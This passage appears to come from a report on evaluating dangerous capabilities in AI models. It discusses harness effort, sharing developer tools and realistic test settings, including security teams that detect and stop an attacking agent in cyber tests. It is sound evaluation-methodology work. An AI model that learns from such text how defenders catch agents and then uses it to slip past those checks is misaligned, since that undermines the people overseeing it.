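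It is less clear how much effort evaluators should put into the harness. Vats and Golev's results suggest that trying several general-purpose harnesses may add little. A harness built for one kind of work might add much more, but an outside evaluator can rarely build one in ten days. Developers could help by sharing their internal tools with evaluators. They should also repeat the tests when those tools improve, because a better harness can narrow the safety margin even if the model stays the same.

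Tests also need realistic surroundings. A model may look safer than it is when tested without human help, and more dangerous than it is when tested without defenders. For cyberattacks, evaluators should add a security team and end the run when it detects and blocks the agent. For biological work, they can use harmless tasks that require similar skills. These tests need scarce experts and may take longer than the few weeks between model releases, so evaluators will probably have to reserve them for the most capable models and for major changes in how people use models.
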